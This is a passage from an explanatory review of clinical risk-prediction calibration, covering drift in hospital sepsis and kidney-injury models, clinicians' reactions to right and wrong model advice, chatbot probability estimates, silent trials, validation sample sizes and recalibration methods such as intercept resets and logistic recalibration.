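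The developers had trained the models on one patient with the condition for every five without it. For sepsis and delirium, this was a much higher share than in the real hospital. As expected, the raw predictions were too high, and the researchers corrected them using held-out patients. After this correction, the AUROC did not change significantly at either hospital for any of the three conditions. However, the calibration curves for sepsis and delirium moved away from the diagonal at higher predicted risks in Nürtingen, and the sepsis curve moved slightly in Bad Oeynhausen. The kidney injury curves did not move.

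Alarms became more frequent in Nürtingen only. The table shows the sepsis model there.

| Nürtingen, sepsis | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 1.67% | 1.49% | 1.24% | 1.66% |
| Patients with an alarm | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| AUROC | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 |

Sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018, but the share of patients with an alarm had risen by 45%. The model missed about the same share of sepsis cases in both years, so almost all the extra alarms were false. Rezk calls this rise in false alarms "overdiagnosis", though the study used old records and no doctor treated anyone because of these alarms.

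Rezk found no significant change in net benefit and concluded that the drift did not affect the models' clinical usefulness. That conclusion follows largely from the low threshold for the sepsis alarm, a risk of 2.67%, at which about 36 false alarms cancel one true positive. The 53 extra alarms per 1,000 patients therefore reduce net benefit by only about 1.5 true positives, which a statistical test could easily miss when there are only 17 cases per 1,000. A threshold this low is reasonable if a false alarm takes a few seconds of a nurse's time. If each one leads to blood tests or antibiotics, the threshold should be higher, and the same drift would reduce net benefit much more.

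The cause is uncertain. Staff in Nürtingen recorded more observations per patient every year, and more data may lead a model to raise more alarms. But records also grew in Bad Oeynhausen, where alarm rates were stable. Rezk suspects that changes in billing codes disturbed the calibration for sepsis and delirium, because the researchers identified those conditions from the codes. They identified kidney injury from laboratory values, which coding policy does not affect. To test whether sample size or event rate explained the difference, they cut the kidney injury data to a smaller sample and a lower event rate, and its calibration still held.

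The rise in Nürtingen began before the Covid-19 pandemic. Rezk cites another hospital where the pandemic had a more sudden effect. The alarm rate of its sepsis model more than doubled, and the hospital then switched the model off.

Drift over a longer period affected the kidney injury models from American veterans' hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues note that patients there became older, took more medication and more often had diabetes or a history of cancer. The event rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, which by itself would mean that patients with a predicted risk of 10% had a real risk of about 8%. Older and sicker patients should have had more kidney injury, so the models' predictions presumably rose while the true risk fell.

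*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis on the same hospitals, compared seven methods for predicting kidney injury and death within 30 days, and found that random forests and neural networks lost less calibration than regression models. This may be because flexible methods can follow the true relation between predictors and outcome more closely, so a change in case mix exposes fewer errors. This advantage does not protect a model from changes in care or records.

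Changes in a hospital's records may affect calibration more than changes in its patients. *Validation is not enough* followed several clinical AI systems after hospitals began using them, and found that calibration worsened earlier and more than the AUROC. The decline was more closely associated with missing inputs, delayed data and changes in which measurements were available than with changes in the patients or the event rate. A hospital that monitors only its patients' ages and illnesses could therefore miss the problem for some time.

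### Effects on patients

None of these studies links a calibration error in a warning system to patient harm, such as death or delayed treatment. Most could not have. Clinicians did not see the scores at Mass General Brigham or in the study by Tuttle and colleagues, and Rezk worked with old records. The alarms were live at the four American health systems and in Houston, but Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure outcomes such as mortality, and Ostermayer and colleagues could not assess them.

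Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests better outcomes with an Epic sepsis model. It compared patients before and after a hospital introduced an alert based on the original version, and found that the odds of a sepsis patient dying in hospital were 44% lower afterward. However, the researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, and a campaign against sepsis can lead doctors to diagnose milder cases, which could explain some of the reduction.

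That alone could produce a fall of this size. Suppose 100 patients have a sepsis code before the alert and 20 of them die. After the alert, equally ill patients die at the same rate, but doctors also give the code to 60 people with mild infections, all of whom survive. The odds of death fall by 43%, from 20:80 to 20:140, even though the alert saves no lives.

Even a real improvement would be weak evidence about the effect of calibration, because the study did not compare a calibrated alarm with a miscalibrated one. A badly scaled score can still help patients if the hospital happens to choose a useful cut-off and the alarm brings a nurse to the bedside sooner, while good calibration may not help if staff have already noticed the illness.

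Version 2 seems to give some warning before staff act. At the four health systems, it flagged the cases it caught a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. At Mass General Brigham, excluding scores after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics left the AUROC for Sepsis-3 unchanged. Excluding those after the first lactate test lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75, which suggests some of the model's skill comes from tests doctors order when they are already worried.

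Dutta and colleagues cite research that associates each hour of delay in treating sepsis with a 4% increase in mortality. Multiplying this figure by the hours of warning would estimate the deaths an alarm prevents only if doctors treated patients as soon as the alarm appeared and the delay itself caused the extra deaths. Patients treated late may differ in other ways, such as having less typical symptoms. The estimate would also leave out patients without sepsis who receive antibiotics because of a false alarm, the group that a miscalibrated score with a badly chosen cut-off increases most.

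## Whether clinicians act on the predicted number

The net benefit calculations assume that clinicians treat every patient whose predicted risk reaches the threshold and nobody else. Calibration makes no difference to patients if clinicians ignore the number, but a miscalibrated model does all the calculated harm if they always follow it. Researchers have observed both kinds of behaviour. Clinicians also weigh the predicted risk against the estimate they have already made.

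### Clinicians' own estimates

Clinicians usually overestimate probabilities when they estimate them unaided. For *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues surveyed 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in American primary care, about half of them doctors in training. Participants read four cases and, without looking anything up, estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel derived the correct ranges from published research. The table shows the median estimates, with the panel's ranges in brackets.

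| Case | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (below 0.05%) |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

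Many respondents would also have treated patients who were unlikely to be ill. After a clear chest X-ray, 73% would still have prescribed antibiotics for pneumonia. The urinary case was a man with foul-smelling urine and no pain. After a positive culture, 71% would have given him antibiotics, although his probability of infection was at most 8%.

A calibrated starting probability would correct some of these estimates but not others. Dividing the odds after a test by the odds before it shows how much weight the respondents gave to the result. For a clear chest X-ray, the median factor was 0.3, which agrees with the research. If they had started from 25% to 42% instead of 80% and applied the same factor, they would have ended at 9% to 18%, almost exactly the panel's range. For a positive exercise test, they multiplied the odds by 21, but the factor found in research is 2 to 2.7. Even if they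 had started from the correct 1% to 4.4%, they would have ended at 18% to 49%, far above the true 2% to 11%, so for that test doctors need a calculator that includes the result.

Morgan and colleagues think calculators may already have helped, because the starting estimates were more accurate for heart disease, which has well-known calculators, than for the other conditions. But one of the calculators they cite, the coronary model by Genders and colleagues, overestimated risk in Innsbruck. If a doctor's own estimate is too high, a calculator that also overestimates will reinforce the error.

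Doctors may also not think in probabilities at all. One respondent told the researchers that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine". A correct number might not have changed every prescription either, since antibiotics can be worth giving when pneumonia is only moderately likely. The overestimation also occurs outside the United States. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports it among 414 family physicians in Istanbul, in all six cases they judged.

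### Right and wrong advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested how clinicians respond when a model is wrong. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause. Some cases came with no predictions, some with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and some with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older.

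| Advice | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by almost four times as much as the standard model raised it. At those rates, a model that is biased for one patient in five and sound for the rest would leave overall accuracy about the same.

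The explanations were heatmaps showing the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the prediction. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that some maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw the maps did 2.3 points better with the biased model than those who did not, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have made no difference. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, in which explanations also did little. The neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, a further gain that could be due to chance.

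Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested ratings from what they believed was an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In another experiment, Gaube and colleagues labelled some human-written advice as coming from an AI, and inaccurate advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried.

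One proposed remedy is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three diseases in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). Some clinicians saw every prediction, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The table covers only the decisions for which the model's prediction was wrong, plus a small share for which it was correct but the researchers hid it to imitate an imperfect filter.

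| | No model | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions ended the excess of unneeded treatment, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without a model. Perhaps they took a missing prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient did not have it, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. In respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one. Clinicians who had used decision support before showed almost no increase in missed treatments, but they were also older and more often physicians, so experience with such tools may not be the reason.

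Other clinicians make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. When Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists a model's probabilities, the radiologists' performance did not improve on average. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises the explanation: the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and overlooked how far the model's information overlapped with their own. Suppose a disease is present in half of all patients, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow puts the probability at 70%. The model has examined the same shadow and also gives 70%. Two independent pieces of evidence of that strength would justify 84%, but both estimates rely on the same evidence, so the right answer is still close to 70%.

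*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) reports that many radiologists replaced a model's confident predictions with their own less accurate judgements, even though the researchers had told them the scores were well calibrated. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians working with a diagnostic language model rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis when the model was wrong, but they sometimes failed to adopt its correct suggestions.

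### Calibration without a change in accuracy

An experiment on calibration alone would show clinicians two versions of the same model, one with correct risks and one with, say, all the odds doubled. Both versions would rank patients identically, so any difference in decisions would come from calibration. None of these experiments did this. The biased model in the 2023 study overestimated older patients' risk of pneumonia, so it ranked patients badly as well as giving wrong risks. The mammography readers saw a suggested category with no probability. In the 2025 study, the researchers rescaled the scores so that 50 separated "unlikely" from "likely" for every disease, however common it was, so a score of 50 did not mean a 50% risk. These studies measured the harm of wrong advice in general, and nobody can tell from them how much harm miscalibration would do by itself.

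A November 2026 experiment did isolate the effect of calibration, but with novices. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 people recruited online estimated the probability that a pictured white blood cell was cancerous. They first practised with the true answers, then worked with a model that was right about 94% of the time, and finally worked without help. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only "cancerous" or "not cancerous".

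Only the group that saw the over-cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The typical gap between their stated probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from about 25 percentage points to 20. All three groups initially classified about 70% of the cells correctly, and their accuracy improved by similar amounts. Participants at first gave near-certain answers far too often, and seeing the cautious probabilities seems to have led them to hedge, but they did not learn which cells were harder to judge.

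This result suggests that people pick up a model's general level of certainty. If clinicians do the same, a model with miscalibrated risks might also affect how they judge patients for whom they have no prediction. But the result does not show that miscalibrated risks lead to better decisions. The researchers measured the participants' judgements after the model was removed, in a single session with no patients, and half of the cells were cancerous by design.

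### Showing a risk or recommending an action

*Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) compares two studies at the University Medical Center in Utrecht that tested displaying predicted risks in the care of real patients. The predicted outcome was nausea or vomiting in the first 24 hours after surgery, which an anaesthetist can help prevent with drugs. Before the first study, the researchers adjusted an existing model to local patients, which raised its calibration slope from 0.57 to 1.00 and its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.68.

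The first study randomly assigned 79 anaesthetists, who treated about 12,000 patients, either to see each patient's predicted risk of nausea or vomiting on screen during the operation or to work as usual. The screen gave no advice about what to do. In the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, anaesthetists who saw the risk used an average of 1.5 preventive measures, compared with 1.0 in the other group. In the lowest tenth, they used slightly fewer than the other group. But 41% of their patients had nausea or vomiting, compared with 43% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the highest-risk tenth, the figures were 68% and 69%.

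Kappen and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the model predicted too poorly, the anaesthetists still gave too few drugs, or the drugs worked less well than in earlier trials. They could not separate these effects. Anaesthetists in the comparison group were already giving more drugs to patients at higher risk, so the model had less to add.

In the second study, researchers added a recommended treatment to the displayed risk. Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model*, compared 1,483 patients before and after the change from usual care to this display. Anaesthetists gave patients at greater risk 0.5 more drugs on average, and the odds of nausea or vomiting fell by 40%. If 43% of patients would otherwise have been affected, as in the first study's comparison group, this would reduce the figure to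 about 31%. Among high-risk patients, the odds fell by 55%.

This second result is less certain because the study was not randomised. Of the 42 senior anaesthetists who took part, 34 had also been in the first trial and had received its results, which may have led them to prescribe more. Still, prescribing and nausea both changed most in high-risk patients, and a general change in prescribing habits would not obviously produce that pattern.

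Kappen, van Loon and colleagues (2016) interviewed eight anaesthetists and surveyed everyone in the first trial for *Barriers and facilitators perceived by physicians when using prediction models in practice*. Their findings help to explain why a recommendation might matter. Decisions about preventing nausea were mostly intuitive, and those who had seen the predicted risks said that they used them but could not explain how. They also pointed out that the model did not weigh the benefits of the drugs against their harms. A recommendation includes a threshold based on this weighing, whereas a display that shows only a risk leaves each anaesthetist to choose a threshold during an operation.

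Neither study varied how well the model was calibrated. The first shows that giving clinicians a calibrated risk can fail to improve outcomes, and the second shows that it may help when the display also includes a recommended action. It is unknown whether the same recommendations would have helped with the unadjusted model.

### What each display does with a wrong risk

Suppose the hospital had kept the original model with its slope of 0.57. Taken by itself, that slope means that patients with a predicted risk of 15% have a real risk of about 27%. If the software recommended a preventive drug only at predicted risks of 20% or more, these patients would not get it. An anaesthetist who saw only the recommendation would have no reason to question it, but one who saw the predicted 15% could at least compare it with experience and give the drug anyway.

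To make that comparison, clinicians need to know how often the outcome occurs, and many do not. One senior anaesthetist in the interviews guessed that about 1 patient in 10 had nausea or vomiting after surgery, when the real figure was more than 4 in 10. Another said that the wards rarely reported back. In the experiments with wrong advice, clinicians who saw a model's predictions mostly failed to correct them. The radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues did override their model, but often when it was right.

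An alarm looks the same for a patient just above the cut-off as for one far above it, so staff cannot discount the doubtful cases. They can only learn to distrust every alarm, which is a risk with sepsis warnings that are mostly false. A recommendation is more effective than a bare risk because clinicians follow it more closely, but for the same reason a miscalibrated recommendation should do more of the harm that net benefit calculations predict. A sensible compromise is to show the risk and the threshold beside the recommendation, so that clinicians can see how close the case was. No study has yet compared these displays using a deliberately miscalibrated model, so the case for this compromise rests on reasoning.

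### Asking a chatbot for a probability

Clinicians can also ask a chatbot how likely a diagnosis is. Chatbots run on large language models, which generate text by repeatedly choosing a probable next word. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, warn against treating the probability of that next word as a pre-test probability, which is how often such patients have the disease. When a user asks for a risk in plain language, the model writes a percentage as part of its answer. This percentage differs from both of those probabilities, and only a comparison with real outcomes can show whether it is calibrated.

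An early study, *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (March 2025), tested models including GPT-3.5 on patient records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and MIMIC-IV. The language models were much worse at ranking patients than conventional models trained on the same hospitals' data. Adding examples of other patients to the prompt usually helped but did not close the gap.

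A 2026 study, *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, had more encouraging results. At three stages of illness, a language model estimated the risk that patients with bleeding around the brain would later lose blood supply to part of it. The calibration slopes were 0.81, 0.90 and 0.97. At the third stage the intercept was −0.35, so a predicted risk of 40% corresponded to a real risk of about 32%. That is better calibration than many purpose-built models achieve in a new hospital. But the study was small, and the confidence interval for the first-stage slope ran from 0.44 to 1.18. A slope near 0.44 would mean the predicted risks were far too extreme.

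The stated risks were also only moderately informative. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, was between 0.183 and 0.189, where 0 is perfect. Judging from the study's other figures, about 30% of patients had the complication, and predicting 30% for everyone would have scored 0.21.

Other studies have compared a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. A doctor who asks for a diagnosis may well treat that confidence as the patient's risk, though the two are different quantities. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was third in accuracy and the best calibrated. Larger models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series were better calibrated than smaller ones.

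Two models can also have nearly the same overall error but very different calibration. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, also from 2026, compared Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on 200 test cases of blistering diseases of the mouth. Their Brier scores for the chosen diagnosis were 0.104 and 0.109, a difference well within chance. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 25 percentage points for Claude and 8 for Gemini. Claude could have such a large gap and such a low Brier score only if most of its answers were right and its stated confidence was too low. A doctor who waited for high confidence before acting would have held back in many cases where Claude's diagnosis was correct.

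## Testing and recalibrating a model at a new site

Clinicians mostly fail to correct wrong risk estimates, so a hospital should check a model's predictions before clinicians see them. It can run the model on local patients without showing the results, compare the predicted risks with actual outcomes, and work out why they differ before choosing a correction.

### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, or "shadow mode", the software calculates a risk for each new patient and stores it where clinicians cannot see it. Analysts later compare the stored risks with the patients' outcomes. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines this as testing a model forward in time, in the setting where it will be used, without affecting care.

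A silent trial can reveal faults that a test on old records would miss. Old records are complete by the time an analyst opens them, but a live model has to predict from whatever data has arrived. If a blood count comes back two hours after the model runs, the prediction is made without it. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) recommends using the silent phase to check calibration, performance in subgroups, missing data and delays, and to count how often the model is run on patients it was not built for.

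A silent trial also keeps the outcomes usable for testing the model, because nobody acts on its predictions and so it can neither prevent nor cause the events it predicts. Doctors still treat patients as they did before, so the trial measures risk under the hospital's usual care. That is the right risk for deciding whether to add something to usual care, but it is too low for deciding whether to start a treatment that many of the patients already receive, which was the complaint about PREVENT and statins.

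Some hospitals run the silent phase without checking calibration. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, covering 1,052 admissions to its heart services. The team measured accuracy, precision, sensitivity and the F1-score. These metrics are all calculated from counts of right and wrong classifications, and none compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies.

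*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) reports that researchers name and report silent trials in different ways and have no formal guidance for them. In *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025), McCradden, London and colleagues call the shortage of local evidence a major gap in knowledge. Their collaboration, Project CANAIRI, is now writing guidance for silent trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

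### How many patients the test needs

The precision of a calibration curve depends more on the number of events than on the number of patients. Van Calster and colleagues suggest at least 200 events and 200 non-events. If 3% of patients have the outcome, it takes about 6,700 patients to get 200 events. Great Ormond Street's heart services have about 2,100 admissions a year, so a service that size would need more than three years to reach that number.

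*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) shows how much chance can distort a calibration curve drawn from few patients. The researchers took a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with Covid-19, assumed that its predicted risks were exactly right, and simulated 100 validation studies of 100 patients each. About 43 patients deteriorated in each study. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed frequency on the curves ranged from 0% to about 30%. At a predicted risk of 90%, it ranged from about 60% to 100%. Many hospitals that ran such a study would have recalibrated a model that needed no correction.

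Riley and colleagues recommend calculating the number of patients for each model instead of relying on a fixed rule. The researcher enters the expected event rate, the expected AUROC, the spread of predicted risks, the decision thresholds, and how narrow the confidence intervals should be. Free software then gives a sample size for each measure, and the study needs the largest of them. For the Covid-19 model, the required sample sizes were 423 patients for the O/E ratio, 347 for the AUROC, 407 for the net benefit at a 30% threshold, and 949 for the calibration slope. To see the effect of sample size, they simulated the calibration curves again at several sample sizes.

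| Patients | Events | Spread of the curves at most predicted risks |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 percentage points |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 points |
| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 points |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 points |

A study size of 949 was chosen because more than doubling it would have narrowed the spread only a little. Even 200 events left a spread of 15 points or more, so the older rule is only a minimum. The required number rises if the local patients resemble one another more closely than the original patients did.

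Riley and colleagues recommend that, at a minimum, the calibration curve be precise around the thresholds doctors will use. The total number of events can be a poor guide to that precision. For a calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.76 and an event rate of 3%, in the simulation design of Van Calster and Vickers, only about 84 of 6,700 patients would have a predicted risk between 15% and 25%. The margin of error on their event rate would be about 8 percentage points either way, so a hospital using a 20% threshold would learn little from three years of data. It would learn much more if it used a 5% threshold, because about 1,540 patients would have a predicted risk between 3% and 7%, and the margin would be about 1 point.

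### Subgroups and average errors

A single calibration curve for all patients can hide different errors in different groups. The old chest-pain tables overestimated risk far more for patients referred for CT than for those referred for a catheter procedure, so one curve would not have accurately described either group. A hospital can check any group by comparing the group's average predicted risk with its event rate.

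Van Calster and colleagues warn that ever finer groups soon become too small to be informative. In the earlier smoking example, the model gave 100 smokers a risk of 10% and 15 of them had the disease. Chance could explain that gap, because 15 in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 23%. Showing the error clearly would take about 400 smokers. It is therefore better to choose in advance a few groups for which there is reason to expect a different error, such as patients who arrive by a different route or patients on a ward with different testing habits.

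Another problem, shown by You et al., is that pooling a subgroup's data across hospitals skews the result towards the hospitals where that subgroup is common. If a hospital group combines its data on patients over 80, the two hospitals with the most elderly patients may determine the result, and it may be wrong for the other hospitals.

Many studies of machine learning reduce the calibration curve to an average calibration error. This average can mislead, partly because it is biased in small samples, as Ebrahim (2026) notes in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*. In a band of 50 patients who each have a true risk of 20%, the observed frequency typically misses 20% by 4 or 5 points by chance, and the measure counts this as error even if the model correctly predicts 20% for each patient.

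A large error near the threshold can also have little effect on the average error. Suppose a model is exactly right for 95% of patients but predicts a 30% risk for the other 5%, whose real risk is 10%. The average error is only 1 percentage point, but if the threshold is 20%, all of that 5% get the wrong treatment.

The event rate also affects how strict a limit on calibration error is. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, proposes eight criteria for deciding whether a model is ready for use. The calibration criterion is an average error of at most 0.10 on outside patients. If 3% of patients have the outcome, a model that gave everybody a risk of zero would have an error of 0.03 and easily meet that criterion.

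### Finding the cause before correcting the risks

Swaminathan and colleagues, in *Against reflexive recalibration*, argue that a hospital with reliable evidence of miscalibration should ask what caused it before fitting a correction. They imagine a model, built at Hospital A, that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B tests the model, finds it miscalibrated and recalibrates it. The miscalibration arose because pathologists at the two hospitals assess tumours differently. Whether other doctors should use the original or the recalibrated model depends on facts that the calibration curve does not show.

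| Pathology at the two hospitals | Better version |
|---|---|
| A's approach is typical, B's is unusual | the original, in most places |
| B's approach is typical, A's is unusual | the recalibrated one, in most places |
| Both approaches are common | whichever matches the hospital's own pathology |
| Three approaches are common | one of three versions, depending on the pathology |
| B is about to adopt A's approach | the original, even at B |

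Swaminathan and colleagues expect reflexive recalibration to cause outright harm in the first and last cases. The first case is a weaker argument against local correction than it looks. If Hospital B's pathology really is unusual and stays that way, the recalibrated version is right for Hospital B's patients, and it does harm only if somebody publishes it for use elsewhere. The last case is more serious, and something similar could happen with the programming error that doubled every patient's odds. If a hospital halves the odds to compensate and the vendor then fixes the error in the next release, every predicted risk will be too low.

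A model for delirium in intensive care overestimated risk in a multinational study, apparently because units differed in whom they admitted and how they sedated patients. Another model overestimated the risk of chronic heart and metabolic disease in an Australian survey. Its developers had defined cardiovascular disease differently, and their data came from years when fewer people took statins and blood pressure drugs. A hospital that knows its own sedation policy or disease definitions can anticipate such errors without collecting outcome data.

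They also criticise several teams that recalibrated a Framingham heart model for groups such as Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Indigenous Australians without discussing why the original model was inaccurate for those groups. Shifting the intercept for one ethnic group has the same effect as adding a race coefficient, and researchers usually want a strong causal reason before they add one explicitly.

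The commentary also argues that a separate validation at each hospital is unrealistic, because about 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit and many of these units have fewer than five beds. It is also unclear what counts as "local", since patients in London may differ more from patients in north-east England than from those in Paris. Knowing that a model fails where pathologists grade tumours in a certain way would help every hospital that grades them that way.

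The argument for looking for the cause before recalibrating is persuasive, but investigators often fail to find one. Mishra and colleagues accept statistical recalibration when that happens, or when the cause is a real difference between populations that nobody can remove. While a hospital looks for the cause, it can switch the model off or correct it provisionally, and either is more cautious than continuing to display risks known to be three times too high.

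The right repair also depends on the cause. Wrong units or a misread input need a software fix, and a different definition of the outcome requires agreement on what the model should predict. If doctors have been preventing events by acting on the predictions, recalibrating could lead them to stop treating the patients who benefit. The corrections described next are for errors that remain after these checks.

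### Corrections, from one number to a new model

The simplest correction resets the intercept by adding the same constant to the log odds of every prediction. In the earlier example, where the event rate fell from 30% to 10%, the constant is ln 0.259 = −1.35. A displayed risk of 40% has log odds of −0.405, and subtracting 1.35 gives −1.755, which corresponds to the true risk of 14.7%.

The hospital can calculate this constant from the old and new event rates alone, which it may know without linking any prediction to an outcome. Or it can run the model on local patients and use regression to find the constant that makes the expected number of events equal the observed number. It is useful to do both, because the two answers should agree if only the event rate has changed, and a clear disagreement means that something else changed too.

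Correcting a model's odds by even a single number requires enough local data to estimate that number. With 100 local patients and an event rate of 10%, chance can make the corrected odds wrong by a factor of about two in either direction. With 500 patients, the factor is about 1.4.

Resetting the intercept leaves the slope as it was, so it cannot help if the risks are too extreme. Logistic recalibration, which the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958, estimates two numbers:

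new log odds = a + b × old log odds.

If the local data give a = −0.5 and b = 0.6, recalibration raises a displayed risk of 10% to 14%, but lowers 50% to 38% and 80% to 58%. Patients stay in the same order of risk as long as b is positive.

Isotonic regression sorts local patients by predicted risk and fits the step function that comes closest to their outcomes without ever decreasing. It merges neighboring steps whenever the step for higher predictions would have a lower event rate. Because it doesn't assume that the error follows a simple formula, it can fit a rising curve of any shape, but it can also fit chance variation. For example, if none of the 15 local patients with the lowest predictions had the outcome, the method would assign a risk of exactly 0% to every later patient in that range.

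A full refit keeps the list of predictors and re-estimates all their weights from local data. It is the only one of these methods that can correct for a changed relation between a predictor and the outcome, such as the weakening link between cholesterol and dementia in older people. Because it is in effect a new model, it has all the problems of a model built on few patients. In Ebrahim's simulations with eight predictors, even 3,000 patients were often too few. With penalised logistic regression or either of the two better machine-learning models, 63% to 83% of samples of that size gave a model whose average risk, intercept and slope were all close to the truth at event rates of 10% and 30%. At an event rate of 3%, the share was 35% to 50%.

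Mishra and colleagues offer a different way to use limited data. They keep Cox's two numbers but give more weight to patients near the decision threshold, since calibration at that point determines the net benefit. A patient's weight is

exp(−(o − R)² / λ),

where R is the threshold, o is the smoothed event rate among patients with similar predictions, and λ controls how fast the weights fall. With a threshold of 20% and λ = 0.01, patients whose observed rate is 20% count fully, those at 10% or 30% count for 0.37, and those at 40% count for 0.02. A larger λ brings the method back to ordinary recalibration.

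The weighting improves accuracy near the threshold by discarding information from patients further away, so the two estimates become less certain. If the average weight is 0.4, the hospital has in effect used 40% of its patients. Mishra and colleagues suggest first checking whether the method is worthwhile. The analyst holds the ratio of harm to benefit fixed, calculates the net benefit of the original score at every possible cut-off, and finds the maximum. If ordinary logistic recalibration comes within one standard error of that maximum, a more elaborate method has little to add. Mishra and colleagues also developed a stricter version that searches for the intercept and slope with the highest net benefit, and recommend it when net benefit matters more than good calibration over a range of risks.

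Weighted recalibration makes most sense when a hospital uses the model for one decision with a settled threshold. Ordinary recalibration is safer for a score that several clinics use or that patients will see as a number.

### An intercept reset in Kawasaki disease

Kawasaki disease inflames young children's blood vessels and can leave dangerous bulges, or aneurysms, in the heart's arteries. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, built a model to predict medium and giant aneurysms from seven routine measurements. In their training data from Suzhou, 39 of 1,635 children had such aneurysms. They artificially rebalanced the data, keeping the total the same, so that 802 of the records, or 49%, were cases.

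The model then predicted risks as if nearly half of all children developed large aneurysms. In the Suzhou children held back for testing, the observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio was 0.054, so the average predicted risk was about 18 times the observed rate. Resetting the intercept brought the ratio to 1.00. The calibration slope stayed at 0.94, and the ranking of the children by predicted risk did not change.

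Resetting the intercept was clearly necessary, but the test of it was weak. Zhang and colleagues fitted the new intercept to the same children on whom they checked it, which guarantees a ratio of 1.00. The Brier score, or average squared error, fell from 0.201 to 0.022, but a model that gave every child the average risk of 2.3% would also score 0.022.

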